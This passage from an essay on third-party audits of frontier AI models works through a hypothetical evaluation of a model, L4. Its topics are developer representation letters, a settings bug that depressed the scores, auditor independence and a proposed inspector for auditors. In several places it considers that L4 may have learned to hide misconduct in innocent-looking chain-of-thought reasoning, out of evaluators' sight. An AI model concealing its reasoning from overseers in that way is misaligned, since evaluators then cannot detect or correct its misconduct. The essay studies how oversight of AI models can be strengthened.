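The evaluator asks for an index of the surviving records. The index has a gap where she said there would be one, so the evaluator has little reason to suspect her of hiding something. The evaluator accepts the narrower statement as evidence about recent training. But the older model could have learned to write innocent-looking reasoning before January and passed the habit on to L4, in which case the 300 clean transcripts would be weak evidence against concealment. The evaluator therefore reaches no conclusion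 about concealment.

Had Larkfield revealed the gap on 1 June, the evaluator could have dropped the question or asked for other evidence. ISAE 3000 is stricter about limits that the client imposes. A practitioner who believes such a limit will lead to a disclaimer must not accept the work as an assurance engagement unless the law requires it. This rule stops a company from commissioning a report on a question it has already made unanswerable. An AI evaluator could apply the rule to each question separately.

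Larkfield will also decide whether to invite this evaluator back for L5. To stay on good terms, the evaluator might accept the narrower statement and write something vague about concealment. A fixed fee would not remove this temptation. Brundage and colleagues point out that even if payment doesn't depend on the result, auditors may believe that future work or access does. They note that auditors in other fields often treat a client as a threat to independence if it supplies more than 10% or 15% of their fees. An evaluator whose only clients were six frontier developers paying equal fees would get nearly 17% of its fees from each.

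The letter gives the evaluator some protection. Larkfield agreed to the list in advance, so the evaluator can report the missing line as a fact without accusing anyone. But no wording can oblige Larkfield to rehire an evaluator that criticizes it. Solving that problem requires someone other than the developer to choose or pay the evaluator, and Brundage and colleagues want urgent research on how to arrange the payment.

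On 22 June a Larkfield engineer finds that a setting on the evaluator's connection, which customers' connections won't have, has been cutting off long answers. Larkfield tells the evaluator the same day, as the checkpoint line requires.

The bug makes two signed statements false: that the tested version had the same settings as the release, and that nothing in its preparation lowered its scores. Nobody lied; the checklist behind the suppression line didn't include answer length. The evaluator still has to ask what else depended on that checklist, and learns that the head of releases had used it too. Larkfield compares every setting again, this time using the servers' configuration files, and finds no other differences.

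Fifteen of the 40 tasks need long answers. L4 had solved one of them, and in the repeat tests it solves five. Its total rises from 12 to 16.

| | Before the correction | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved, out of 40 | 12 (30%) | 16 (40%) |
| 95% confidence interval | 18% to 45% | 26% to 55% |
| Agreed warning line | 50% | 50% |

The intervals treat the 40 tasks as a random sample of similar tasks. L4's corrected score is still below the line, but the evaluator can no longer be confident that L4 would solve fewer than half of all such tasks.

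Larkfield's statement about contrary evidence referred to the results of 17 June, which no longer stand. On 26 June, Larkfield signs an updated letter that covers the new results and renews the other six statements, and the evaluator publishes that day. If Larkfield had signed once and not been contacted again, the evaluator would have published the lower score, relying on a letter Larkfield had in fact signed.

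### What the evaluator would write

The report might read as follows.

> We tested L4 between 3 and 25 June through a connection that Larkfield supplied, and we relied on statements by Larkfield that we could not fully check. The signed statements accompany this report. L4 solved 16 of our 40 computer-intrusion tasks. Its score was 12 until Larkfield told us on 22 June that a setting had cut off L4's longer answers, and we repeated the 15 tasks affected. Before testing, we agreed with Larkfield to treat 20 as a warning line, but 40 tasks are too few for us to rule out that L4 could solve more than half of similar tasks (95% interval: 26% to 55%). The true figure may be higher if Larkfield knows of a better elicitation method than those it gave us. We matched one of Larkfield's own scores with its methods, but could not check whether it has other methods. We reach no conclusion on whether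 L4 conceals misconduct in its reasoning. Larkfield declined to state that it had never exposed the chain of thought to scoring, because it has lost some training records from before January. We saw no concealment in 300 transcripts, but we would also expect to see none if earlier training had taught the model to hide it. These findings apply to L4 with the settings in Annex 1, and readers should not rely on them after a change to its weights, tools or filters.

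The last paragraph gives what Staufer and colleagues call obsolescence criteria, the changes after which readers should stop relying on a result. Brundage and colleagues would go further and have certificates lapse automatically, though they concede that nobody has agreed how large a change should count. Under ISAE 3000, a practitioner has no duty to keep checking after the report date, but must respond if they later learn of facts that might have changed the report. An evaluator can respond only if someone tells it about such facts, so its contract should require Larkfield to send updates for some time after 26 June.

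A letter like this could do harm if readers see the chief executive's signature and assume that the evaluator has verified everything above it. To prevent that, the draft states each dependency beside the finding it affects. This may not be enough, since a news story would probably reduce the report to "independent testers find L4 below the warning line". Evaluators could cheaply measure the letter's effect on readers by showing one group a report that mentions a signed letter and another group the same report without that mention, then asking both how likely the model is to be dangerous. If the first group is much more reassured, the letter should probably stay out of the summary.

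### Who would check the evaluators

A careless evaluator could use the same specimen letter, skip every check in the second table and publish nearly the same report. Readers would have no way to tell, because they couldn't see the file and Larkfield would have no reason to complain.

The PCAOB deals with this for US-listed companies by inspecting audit files. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar non-profit inspector for AI auditors, with standards approved by a government. The inspector could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, impose fines and refer serious cases for enforcement. It could also judge an auditor's work by having a second auditor repeat the engagement with the same access. Brundage and colleagues want many of the inspector's board members to come from outside AI and auditing, and suggest that several governments share the power to appoint them, so that no single government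 or industry controls it.

An inspector could also see inconsistencies that no single evaluator can. Suppose Larkfield tells one evaluator in March that it has scanned every training run, and tells another in May that its scan covers only runs since January. Each statement looks reasonable alone, but someone who read both files would ask Larkfield to explain the difference.

Inspection has its own limits. UK regulators could inspect the auditors of LCF and Babcock, and those audits still failed. An AI inspector would need people who understand model training, and it would have few to recruit from, since the Frontier Model Forum says few outside organisations can do rigorous assessments. Inspection could also become box-ticking. Brundage and colleagues warn that standards usually change over years and AI within months, so an inspector might enforce an outdated checklist. They suggest fixing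 the goals and leaving the methods flexible, which is sensible but makes it harder to show that an evaluator has broken a rule.

An inspector wouldn't by itself end the evaluator's dependence on developers for work and access, or supply the missing technical standards. Brundage and colleagues propose that the inspector set standards for auditors, but they leave open what safety standards governments should hold developers to.

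Evaluators can ask for letters before any of this is in place. US auditors had to obtain representation letters for 25 years before the PCAOB existed. In the meantime, Brundage and colleagues want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to pay for public reviews of audit quality, including whether different auditors reach the same conclusion from the same evidence. Evaluators could help by publishing their letters and the results of each check, redacted where necessary, so that outsiders could start counting how often signed statements were wrong.
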